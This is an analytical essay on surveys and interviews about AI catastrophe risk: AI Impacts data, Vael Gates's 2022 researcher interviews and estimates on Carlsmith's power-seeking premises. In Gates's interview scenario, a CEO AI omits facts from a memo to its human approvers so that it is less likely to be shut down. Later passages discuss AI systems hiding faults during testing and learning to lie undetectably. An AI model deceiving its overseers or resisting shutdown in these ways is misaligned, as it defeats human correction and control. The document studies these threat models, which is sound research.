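AI Impacts offered five answers to the question about prior thought, each with an example, which Grace lists in the AI Impacts FAQ:

| Answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
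| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views …" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

Grace and colleagues combined the bottom two answers into one group and the top two into another, and left out the middle answer. They report each group's median but not its mean. The last two rows below show the percentages as published.

| | Very little or a little (n = 621) | A lot or a great deal (n = 1,113) |
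|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely good" outcome, median | 10% | 15% |
| Share giving more than 10% to "extremely bad" | 34% | 71% |
| Share giving more than 10% to "extremely good" | 68% | 41% |

The 71% is almost certainly a mistake. If 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, their median couldn't be 5%. Their median for an extremely good outcome also couldn't be 15% if only 41% gave it more than 10%. Across all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome. If the 71% were right, the two groups in the table would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the 970 or so people in between.

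Swapping the 71% and the 41% removes all these conflicts. "More than 10%" probably means "at least 10%", since a group with a median of 10% can't have 68% of its members above 10%. The share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome would then be 34% among people who had thought little, about 37% in the middle group and 41% among those who had thought a lot. The unswapped figures appear in both the preprint and Grace and colleagues' journal version, with a caption that describes people who had thought more as substantially less likely to give much weight to extremely good outcomes, but with the swap they are slightly more likely to.

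The remaining link between prior thought and respondents' estimates is modest. The seven-point difference between 34% and 41% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is probably real. The medians for extinction differ in the same direction, though few people would choose 9% as an answer, so a median of 9% probably means that about half the group answered 10% or more. For comparison, the median was 10% among respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5% among those with degrees from North America and Europe. Where people studied therefore seems to be about as strongly associated with their estimates as how much they have thought about the subject.

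Grace and colleagues write that thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it a lot because they are concerned. A single survey can't separate the learning and selection explanations.

### Prior thought is a poor measure of knowing the concepts

The social impacts of smarter-than-human machines include unemployment, inequality, surveillance and how people would spend their time. A researcher could have spent years on these and never encountered instrumental convergence. Another who read and understood Omohundro's argument once as a student might truthfully answer "a little". Answering "a lot" requires only enough thought to have views of one's own, which could include the view that the entire subject is not worth taking seriously.

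Prior thought is a loose proxy for understanding the alignment arguments, so its weak link to catastrophe estimates in the AI Impacts data is compatible with a strong effect of understanding. Suppose that understanding the arguments raises a person's estimate by ten percentage points, and that 40% of people who have thought a lot understand them, compared with 10% of those who have thought little. The groups' average estimates would then differ by 10 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 3 points. The weak link is equally compatible with understanding having no effect, if people who think a lot about the subject tend to be more anxious about it.

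Half of the respondents who had thought little about AI's effects still gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. The subject had come up in conversation a few times at most for this group, so people evidently don't need detailed knowledge of the alignment literature to give an estimate that high. Some may have absorbed the worry from films or the news. The 2023 survey took place a few months after two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers. Others might have put down 5% as a polite way to say "unlikely".

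### Does the survey presuppose the risk?

Some researchers think the questions push people towards worry. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He thinks many of them come from an "existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher believes, and argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

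The assumption about HLMI does not seem to produce the high numbers. It applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the direct questions about extinction, which had higher average answers even though someone who thinks HLMI is impossible could answer 0%. Dietterich's broader point is harder to dismiss, because people can infer from being asked about extinction that somebody takes it seriously. Grace replies that half of the respondents rated more familiar risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. That helps, although the list of familiar risks also included a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right". Comparing the two halves' later estimates would show whether rating other harms first changes them.

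Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that it was vague about what the AI could do and when. He worries that such speculation draws attention away from more urgent problems. His criticism of the general wording is fair, but the control wording does specify a mechanism, if only roughly, and people who received it gave higher estimates. More detailed questions might therefore improve the survey without lowering the estimates.

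Grace replied to both men that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. Dietterich doubts that most respondents do anything like a careful risk analysis, and Grace largely agrees that their forecasts are unreliable. She defends the forecasts as evidence of what researchers think, and they are relevant to the link between beliefs and estimates for the same reason. Critics, including a team at University College London, have not been satisfied, and some point out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote concern about AI risk. Grace says that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. The survey questions are published, so readers can judge them for themselves.

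### Who didn't answer

A survey can also exaggerate concern if unconcerned people leave it. Dropout is unlikely to have done this in 2023, when only 5% of respondents left partway and, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried respondents, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question about extinction. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

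The people who never started are a bigger problem, since they were 85% of those AI Impacts contacted. Grace argues that few of them could have stayed away because of the subject. The opening page of the published 2022 questionnaire describes a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention risk. That year Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including those of two institutes known for working on existential risk, and saw no systematic difference in replies, though she says this was not a careful experiment. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

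How large would the bias have to be? In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose that the true share among all the researchers contacted was 50%, just enough to keep the median at 5%. The survey would still have recorded 57.8% if people with estimates of 5% or more were 1.37 times as likely to reply as everyone else, because

(0.578 / 0.422) ÷ (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 1.37

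With an overall response rate of 15%, that means about 17% of the more worried group and 13% of the less worried group replied. This gap is not large, and any larger one would put the true median below 5%. Grace and colleagues found that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as researchers in general.

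These differences in who replied seem to matter little. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to Scientific American that junior people are more likely to reply. But 56.3% of respondents with over 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the share among all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with twenty or more years in their field. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction, so the missing replies probably lowered the overall result.

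Grace's best evidence against a large bias is the 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject, because they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry about AI. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't create the headline figure. It is weaker evidence that sceptics didn't affect the figure by staying away, as Dietterich did, although they would have had to guess the topic from a vague invitation or open the survey to find out.

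The audience at the Harvard event is an example of strong self-selection. Before the event, the organisers asked a version of AI Impacts' general question that added a note about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a free answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5%, about three times the AI Impacts figure. The changes to the question and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but its size makes it unlikely that most AI Impacts respondents had sought the subject out.

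### Estimates after examples of rare events

The most extreme wording effect comes from the general public. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI and got answers that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they asked. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million. The low answers came from people who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

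That procedure changed both the examples and the answer format. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or suggested that the expected answer was tiny. The "1 in X" format makes very small numbers easy to write, while a percentage format encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100. A proper test on AI researchers would vary the examples and the format separately.

Grace doubts that the result undermines her survey. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would more naturally answer 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or far more, and someone who answers 50% is unlikely to mean one in a million. As of October 2025 she knew of only one study that had observed the effect, and she notes that answers given after the lightning example might be no more reliable than those given without it.

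These points answer the claim that researchers hold tiny probabilities and round them up. They are weaker against the possibility that many respondents have no settled number in mind and take their cue from the question. Grace responds to that possibility with the data on prior thought. People who have thought a lot about advanced AI have presumably come across other examples of unlikely events, so if such examples reliably cut estimates to almost nothing, this group should give much lower estimates than everyone else, but it gives slightly higher ones. The published table appears to contain an error, but the corrected figures show no steep drop either. However, people worried about AI are more likely to think about it a lot, and reading about AI for years is not the same as seeing the odds of a lightning strike just before answering.

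Examples of rare events could change the link between familiarity with alignment concepts and catastrophe estimates if they affected some researchers more than others. If they divided everybody's estimate by the same amount, a rank correlation with familiarity would stay the same. But people with settled views might barely react, while newcomers changed their answers completely. Suppose that researchers who know the alignment arguments give 9% under either format, while those who don't give 5% when answering in percentages and one in a million after reading about lightning. The first group's estimate would be less than twice the second's in one survey and 90,000 times as large in the other, even though each group knew the same things in both.

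## Interviews with about 100 AI researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting the arguments about misspecified goals and instrumental convergence separately. The transcripts show what the researchers thought of each argument after hearing it explained, and why many rejected it. Respondents to AI Impacts' importance question gave a single rating for both ideas and weren't asked for reasons.

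The interviews produced no catastrophe estimates. For a risk figure, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (Gates, 2022) uses the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The interviews are therefore evidence about how recognition relates to acceptance, but they can't show whether people who accept the arguments give higher estimates.

### Who took part

Gates wrote to researchers without an introduction and paid those who agreed to talk. Of the 97 interviewed, 92 came from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and *Interviews*, the project's summary page, describes their selection as random. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), the other five were more senior, had thought about alignment an unusual amount, and were chosen as useful to talk to about safety. Even if all five accepted the alignment argument, leaving them out would lower the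 share who accepted it only from 58% to 56%.

Among the researchers Gates picked at random, those who enjoy speculating about the future of AI were probably more likely to reply to the email. But enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the interviews, since Gates found that most interviewees had not thought much about the world fifty or more years ahead. The interviewees' median estimated age was 30, and 38 of them were PhD students.

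### How Gates put the arguments

Gates first asked whether and when people will build AI, such as a "CEO AI", that is general enough to replace all current human jobs. Gates usually presented the two arguments next, as in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a conversation with an anonymous computational neuroscientist.

For the alignment argument, Gates imagined telling a CEO AI to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. This could go wrong because researchers are not very good at turning human values into formulas a machine can optimise. Gates then asked about the argument that very intelligent AI systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous.

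In the second story, the CEO AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs to submit a one-page memo to get human approval for big plans, and it works out that omitting some information from the memo makes a shutdown less likely. Nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and that this too is dangerous.

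Each argument combines a prediction with a judgement that the result is dangerous, so someone who accepts the prediction but doubts the danger has no simple answer. The word "exactly" makes the first prediction hard to deny, because engineered systems rarely do exactly what their designers intended. Neither argument includes a claim about extinction.

The memo story is also a mild case of instrumental convergence. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 doubted that leading AI systems in 2043 would try to gain power, but withholding a few facts from a memo is a much smaller step. This may be why Gates's interviewees accepted the second argument about as often as the first.

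The script varied between interviews. In an early conversation, published as *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Gates left out the CEO story, and Duvenaud, a professor who had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about the subject, described his own worries instead.

### Turning conversations into yes or no

An assistant tagged most of the transcripts, and Gates helped and occasionally corrected the tags. The assistant was not blinded, and Gates did not check every tag. Anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid.

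Under that rule, 55 of the 95 people with an answer accepted the alignment argument (58%), and 55 of 91 accepted the instrumental-incentives argument (60%). But 58 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point and 40 counted as rejecting it, so at least 18 called it valid at one point and invalid at another. If calling an argument invalid once had counted as rejecting it, at most 37 of 95 people (39%) would have accepted the alignment argument, and at most 44% would have accepted the instrumental-incentives argument. The choice of rule therefore affects acceptance rates by more than most of the differences between groups of researchers.

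Even researchers who clearly said yes could be agreeing with a slightly different claim. The neuroscientist said they "completely agree" with the alignment argument, then explained that society could never settle on an objective for a CEO AI and that governments and companies already abuse people. These are largely worries about who controls AI, and they would remain even if AI did exactly what its designers wanted. Gates returned to the difficulty of aligning an AI with even one person, and the neuroscientist agreed with that too.

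### Who accepted the arguments

Gates and a colleague, Maheen Shermohammed, published some of the comparisons below only as correlations. The table gives the counts that reproduce those correlations. The two rows on AI alignment are approximate.

| | Accepted the alignment argument | Accepted the instrumental-incentives argument |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an answer | 55 of 95 (58%) | 55 of 91 (60%) |
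| Had heard of AI safety | 46 of 73 (63%) | – |
| Had not heard of AI safety | 9 of 22 (41%) | – |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 25 of 39 (64%) | – |
| Had not heard of AI alignment | 30 of 56 (54%) | – |
| Said general AI will happen | 46 of 72 (64%) | 49 of 72 (68%) |
| Said general AI won't happen | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |

People who had heard of AI safety or AI alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the alignment argument, but the evidence is weak. Having heard of AI safety correlated with acceptance at 0.19 (p = 0.07). Acceptance was about ten percentage points higher among those who had heard of AI alignment, with a standard error of about the same size. Acceptance of the instrumental-incentives argument differed in the same direction, again without strong statistical support. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes prior exposure as "weakly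 but fairly robustly" linked to sympathy for the arguments, which seems fair if "robustly" refers to the direction of the link and not its size.

Of the 55 researchers who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. The main advantage of Gates's method is that it showed these people found the argument convincing once someone explained it. A questionnaire that asked only about the term would have recorded them as unfamiliar with the concept.

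Acceptance of the arguments differed more between people who thought general AI would ever exist and people who didn't. Gates calls this belief roughly a prerequisite for concern about the risk, which makes sense because a system that can't be built poses no danger. But people who expected general AI within 50 years did not consistently accept the arguments more often than those who expected it later. Acceptance of the instrumental-incentives argument tended to be highest among people who expected general AI in 50 to 200 years.

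Accepting one argument also only weakly predicted accepting the other. Among the 82 people who later answered a follow-up email, 47 had accepted the alignment argument, 46 the instrumental-incentives argument and 30 both. If the two judgements had been unrelated, about 26 people would have accepted both. Gates combined the two answers into a single measure of sympathy, reasoning that it would be more robust than either alone. Because the answers are only weakly related, the measure may instead mix two separate opinions.

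Acceptance also varied by field. Only 18% of researchers in safety-related areas such as privacy, fairness and robustness rejected the alignment argument, compared with 57% in computer vision. This fits the selection explanation, since people who choose to study how systems fail may be more willing to believe that future systems will fail. But each group had only about 20 people, and Gates calls the results by field "chaotic" and distrusts most of them.

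People who accepted both arguments also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. This was one of more than 350 correlations between interviewees' backgrounds and their answers. About 18 of those would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, and 26 did, so any one of them could easily be due to chance.

### Why some researchers rejected them

One common objection to the alignment argument was that researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, although Gates used this label for a wide mix of answers. Another was that humans have alignment problems too. Company owners, for example, already manage executives whose goals differ from their own, so on this view a misaligned AI should be no more dangerous than a misaligned person.

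Making that second objection requires understanding the concept. Its weak point is the assumption that AI will be no more capable than people. Duvenaud gave Gates an analogy that challenges this assumption, in which primates produced something slightly smarter than themselves and "very slightly unaligned", and now nothing monkeys do influences their future.

Other interviewees said that developers will test AI systems and fix any faults before releasing them. Gates replies that trial and error stops working once a system has a reason to avoid being shut down, because a capable system with that incentive would behave well during the test. The testing objection to the first argument is therefore strong only for someone who rejects the second.

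Some interviewees also thought that an AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. They could agree that a CEO AI would slightly miss its designers' intentions and still expect it to run the company well. Since they reject only the claim that slight misalignment is dangerous, they may disagree with Gates less than the label "invalid" suggests.

The two most common objections to the instrumental-incentives argument were that designers will choose an objective that avoids the problem, and that humans or other AI systems will monitor the system. The neuroscientist's answer was close to the first. They thought the incentive was "very dependent on the objective function", and found it ridiculous to make a CEO AI maximise profit when it could maximise people's happiness. They clearly understood the general danger, because they compared it to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and said that very simple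 objectives go wrong in large, complex systems.

A kinder objective does not remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, though, because an AI cannot maximise happiness once it is switched off, just as Omohundro's robot cannot play chess. For the objection to work, designers would have to build a system that accepts being shut down and continues to accept it as it becomes more capable. An interviewee could reasonably predict that designers will manage this, but choosing a kinder goal isn't enough to achieve it.

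Some interviewees accepted an argument but thought other dangers mattered more. Seventeen said they were more concerned about people misusing AI, and eleven said that general AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The neuroscientist accepted the alignment argument but was not very worried about AI. They dismissed it as a likely cause of societal collapse and named climate change, a pandemic and nuclear war as much more probable causes.

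The objection that depended most on when the interviews took place was that general AI will never arrive. People who held this view most often said they couldn't see how progress at the time would lead to it, and Gates's example of an impressive general system in early 2022 was GPT-3. Today's models can do far more, so new interviews would probably find fewer people rejecting the arguments for this reason.

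In *AI safety arguments*, Lukas Trötzmüller and Gates later paired these objections with counterarguments in an interactive guide, though they worried that readers might resist being argued with on a website. Field later used 42 of the transcripts to write statements for his own survey.

### An interviewer with a view

Gates was not a neutral interviewer. They were part of the AI alignment community, as they told the neuroscientist at the end of the conversation. Gates compares the interviews to therapy, because in both, a good relationship can make someone more open to discussion, regardless of how strong the arguments are. Some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness to a friendly person who was paying them. Interviewees also counted as accepting an argument if they called it valid even once, and Gates sometimes answered their doubts, which gave them several chances to do so.

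All of this probably raised the acceptance rates. It also makes the rejections more informative, because 40 people discussed the alignment argument with a sympathetic interviewer and never called it valid. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain their answers, although a few minutes of explanation may not have been enough for everyone.

### Interest in safety research

Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded response, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. Accepting the alignment argument seems at first sight to matter, because 21% of all those who accepted it were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 10% of those who rejected it.

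But Gates often skipped the question with people who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Among the 50 people with answers to both questions, the shares were 32% and 31%. For the instrumental-incentives argument, they were 34% and 25%, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 50.

Gates suspects that interviewees understood the question as a practical one about whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing research. The neuroscientist had accepted the alignment argument but said they had their own interests and priorities, and would want to be convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years. Timing seems to matter more for interest than for acceptance, since interest was lower among people who expected general AI later, and nobody who thought it would never happen was interested.

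### Lasting changes of mind

In the later interviews, Gates asked whether people had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 people who answered, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, so the 41% who said yes is higher than the share in the whole group. If nobody else changed their mind, that share would be 25%.

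In late July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. About half (42) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to take new actions in their work. People who had reported changing their minds during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), so they were probably not just being polite in the interview.

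A lasting effect could mean that a researcher became more convinced or less convinced. Someone who had never considered the instrumental-incentives argument might now believe it, or might have worked out for the first time why they don't. About 60% of those who hadn't accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The follow-up had no comparison group of researchers who talked to Gates about something else, so controlled experiments are a better test of persuasion.

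Almost none of the 12 people who reported taking new actions had heard of AI alignment before the interview, and none were among the 13 who had said they were interested in working on it.

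## Estimates among people who know the arguments well

Gates's interviewees heard the arguments in a few minutes and gave no probabilities. A smaller number of people have studied the same arguments closely and estimated the probability of each step. Among them, twelve reviewers of one long report on the subject gave overall probabilities of catastrophe ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. This range suggests that disagreement about catastrophe doesn't come mainly from not knowing the concepts.

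### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 because they seek power in ways nobody intended. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His argument concerns "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

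Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| Short name | Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
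| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty covers both the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, because he is interested only in misalignment that leads to power-seeking. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates the two ideas, claiming that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and that some of those systems will seek power, but it cautions that its claims are not identical to Carlsmith's premises.

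Carlsmith gives the alignment difficulty premise only a 40% probability, even though he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. Developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, which is easier to build. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that, and testing should expose many faults in advance unless the system manages to hide them. So someone can firmly believe in instrumental convergence and still give this premise less than an even chance.

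In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note on the change gives no new probabilities for the premises. Doubling his figure for alignment difficulty to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%. Leaving that figure alone and raising timelines to 90% and disempowerment to 60% would bring it to 10.7%. The new total therefore doesn't show whether he had become more convinced that alignment is hard. By November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, his estimate was still in double digits, and he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than was typical at Anthropic.

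Carlsmith's original estimate was also unstable. He reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, so even a well-informed person's estimate can vary tenfold without new information. Using low values for every premise gave a total of about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%.

### Changing only the alignment and power-seeking premises

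If the other four premises stay at Carlsmith's values, they multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.198. A person's total estimate is their probability for alignment difficulty times their probability for power-seeking, multiplied by 0.198.

| Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 65% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 65% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 90% | 13.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 19.8% |

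Moving from clear scepticism about both premises to certainty multiplies the overall estimate by about 33, but raises it to only about one in five, because developers might not build such systems by 2070 and people might regain control of them.

Part of any link between accepting the premises and giving a high total is therefore just multiplication. The size of this built-in link is easy to work out. If *T* is the total and *p*₁ to *p*₆ are the six probabilities, then

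log *T* = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*₆

Suppose that people's answers to the six premises are unrelated to each other and vary equally on this scale, with variance *v*. The variance of log *T* is 6*v*, and its covariance with any one premise is *v*, so the correlation is

*r* = *v* / √(*v* · 6*v*) = 1/√6 ≈ 0.41

Anyone who surveyed such people would find a correlation of 0.41 between the belief that alignment is difficult and the logged catastrophe estimate. The correlation would result from how they calculated the estimate and would not explain why they believed the premise. Some might even have started with a total that felt right and chosen premise probabilities to match.

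### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI safety researchers and others to review a draft of the report. Twelve of them let Open Philanthropy publish their comments. The table shows estimates from the ten who answered most of Carlsmith's questions in his format, along with his own. Reviewers didn't have to calculate their totals from the premises.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
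|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
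| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Of the other two, an anonymous computer scientist gave a total below 0.001%, and Nate Soares, who regrouped the premises, gave more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number "much too low".

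Reviewers with high and low totals differed most on power-seeking and alignment difficulty. The median for power-seeking was 85% among the four reviewers in the table with totals of 9% or more, and 45% among the six with totals of 3.5% or less. The medians for alignment difficulty were 72.5% and 35%, and those for disempowerment were 72% and 40%. The two groups differed somewhat less on timelines and hardly at all on incentives. With ten people this is only a rough pattern, but it is what one would expect if accepting the arguments about alignment and power-seeking affects estimates even among people who all know those arguments.

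Some people do not fit the pattern. Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, yet his total was a tenth as large. He expected such systems to arrive later, thought people would find it easier to regain control of them, and doubted that a world run by slightly misaligned AI would necessarily be so bad. The anonymous engineer thought alignment difficulty more likely than Kokotajlo did but still gave a total of 2%, expecting early warnings to prevent the first trillion-dollar failure.

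Wallace's total is low mostly because he put timelines at 10%. If somebody did build APS systems by 2070, his other answers imply a 17% chance of disempowerment, compared with 8% for Carlsmith's. AI has advanced so far since these reviews that 10% now looks much too low. If Wallace had put timelines at 90% and left his other answers unchanged, his total would be about 15%. His 2% therefore shouldn't count as evidence that he rejects the alignment arguments.

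Thorstad's total is the clearest sign that someone can know the arguments well and still think catastrophe very unlikely. Kokotajlo's total is about three million times as large. Thorstad wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence than Carlsmith had given, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

### Superforecasters and the later premises

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected answers to the same questions from 21 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, ten of whom were also AI experts. All 21 read the report and answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compared the group's final medians,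 from May 2023, with his original figures.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more convinced than Carlsmith that alignment would be difficult, but their overall estimate was a fifth of his. The product of their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty is 42%, twice his 21%. The product for the remaining premises is 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about what happens after people build systems that are hard to align.

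Much of this depends on whether humans can recover from a serious failure. The superforecasters put the chance of disempowerment at 5% even after misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, so they expect people to regain control 19 times out of 20. Carlsmith also sees a big gap between damage on that scale and disempowerment, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, but he doubts that warnings will be enough. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody detects, and a more capable system will be better at judging when misbehaviour would fail. Soares expects few useful warnings, because he thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which AI could do enormous damage but people could still stop it.

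Unlike the other premises, the catastrophe premise is partly a moral question. Two people could agree about everything AI systems will do and still disagree about whether a future run by them would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40%.

In their individual answers, superforecasters who gave alignment difficulty a higher probability tended to give higher totals. Six gave it at least 70%, and four of those six put the total at 5% or more. Of the 14 who gave it a lower probability, only one clearly put the total that high, and another gave a total of "20% or around 0%". One AI expert, however, was certain of alignment difficulty but gave power-seeking only 0.001%, so the total came to 0.000002%.

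Multiplication can't explain all of this link, because some people's totals don't match the product of their premise probabilities. One AI expert gave a total of 15%, but their prem,ise probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, but theirs multiply to less than 0.01%. They may have been thinking of disasters outside Carlsmith's scenario, or they may not have multiplied the probabilities. People who found alignment difficult to achieve gave a high total even when their premise probabilities implied a lower one. A general attitude towards AI risk could produce both the high total and the view that alignment is difficult.

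In a smaller survey in 2022, a health economist put versions of Carlsmith's premises to 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The experts and non-experts largely agreed on alignment, and differed substantially only over whether humanity could contain or correct an AI that was already seeking power. Non-experts put the chance of failure at about 50%, while experts put it at about 75%. This gap accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. The economist suspected a selection effect, since people who find AI very worrying are the most likely to become experts on it.

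### Do six steps make the risk look smaller?

Soares and several others objected to the format itself. Carlsmith's structure has six premises, all of which must be true for a catastrophe to happen. A forecaster who has no idea about any of them and answers 50% to each gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. If the structure instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same answers would give a 98.4% chance of catastrophe.

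Critics call this danger the "multiple-stage fallacy". People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. They may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if AI has already overcome enough human resistance to do a trillion dollars of damage, people's defences are probably worse than a forecaster would assume today, so the probability of disempowerment should be higher.

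Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Participants in a discussion described in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* agreed that his structure leans towards optimism, but they didn't think switching to an equally pessimistic one was the right correction.

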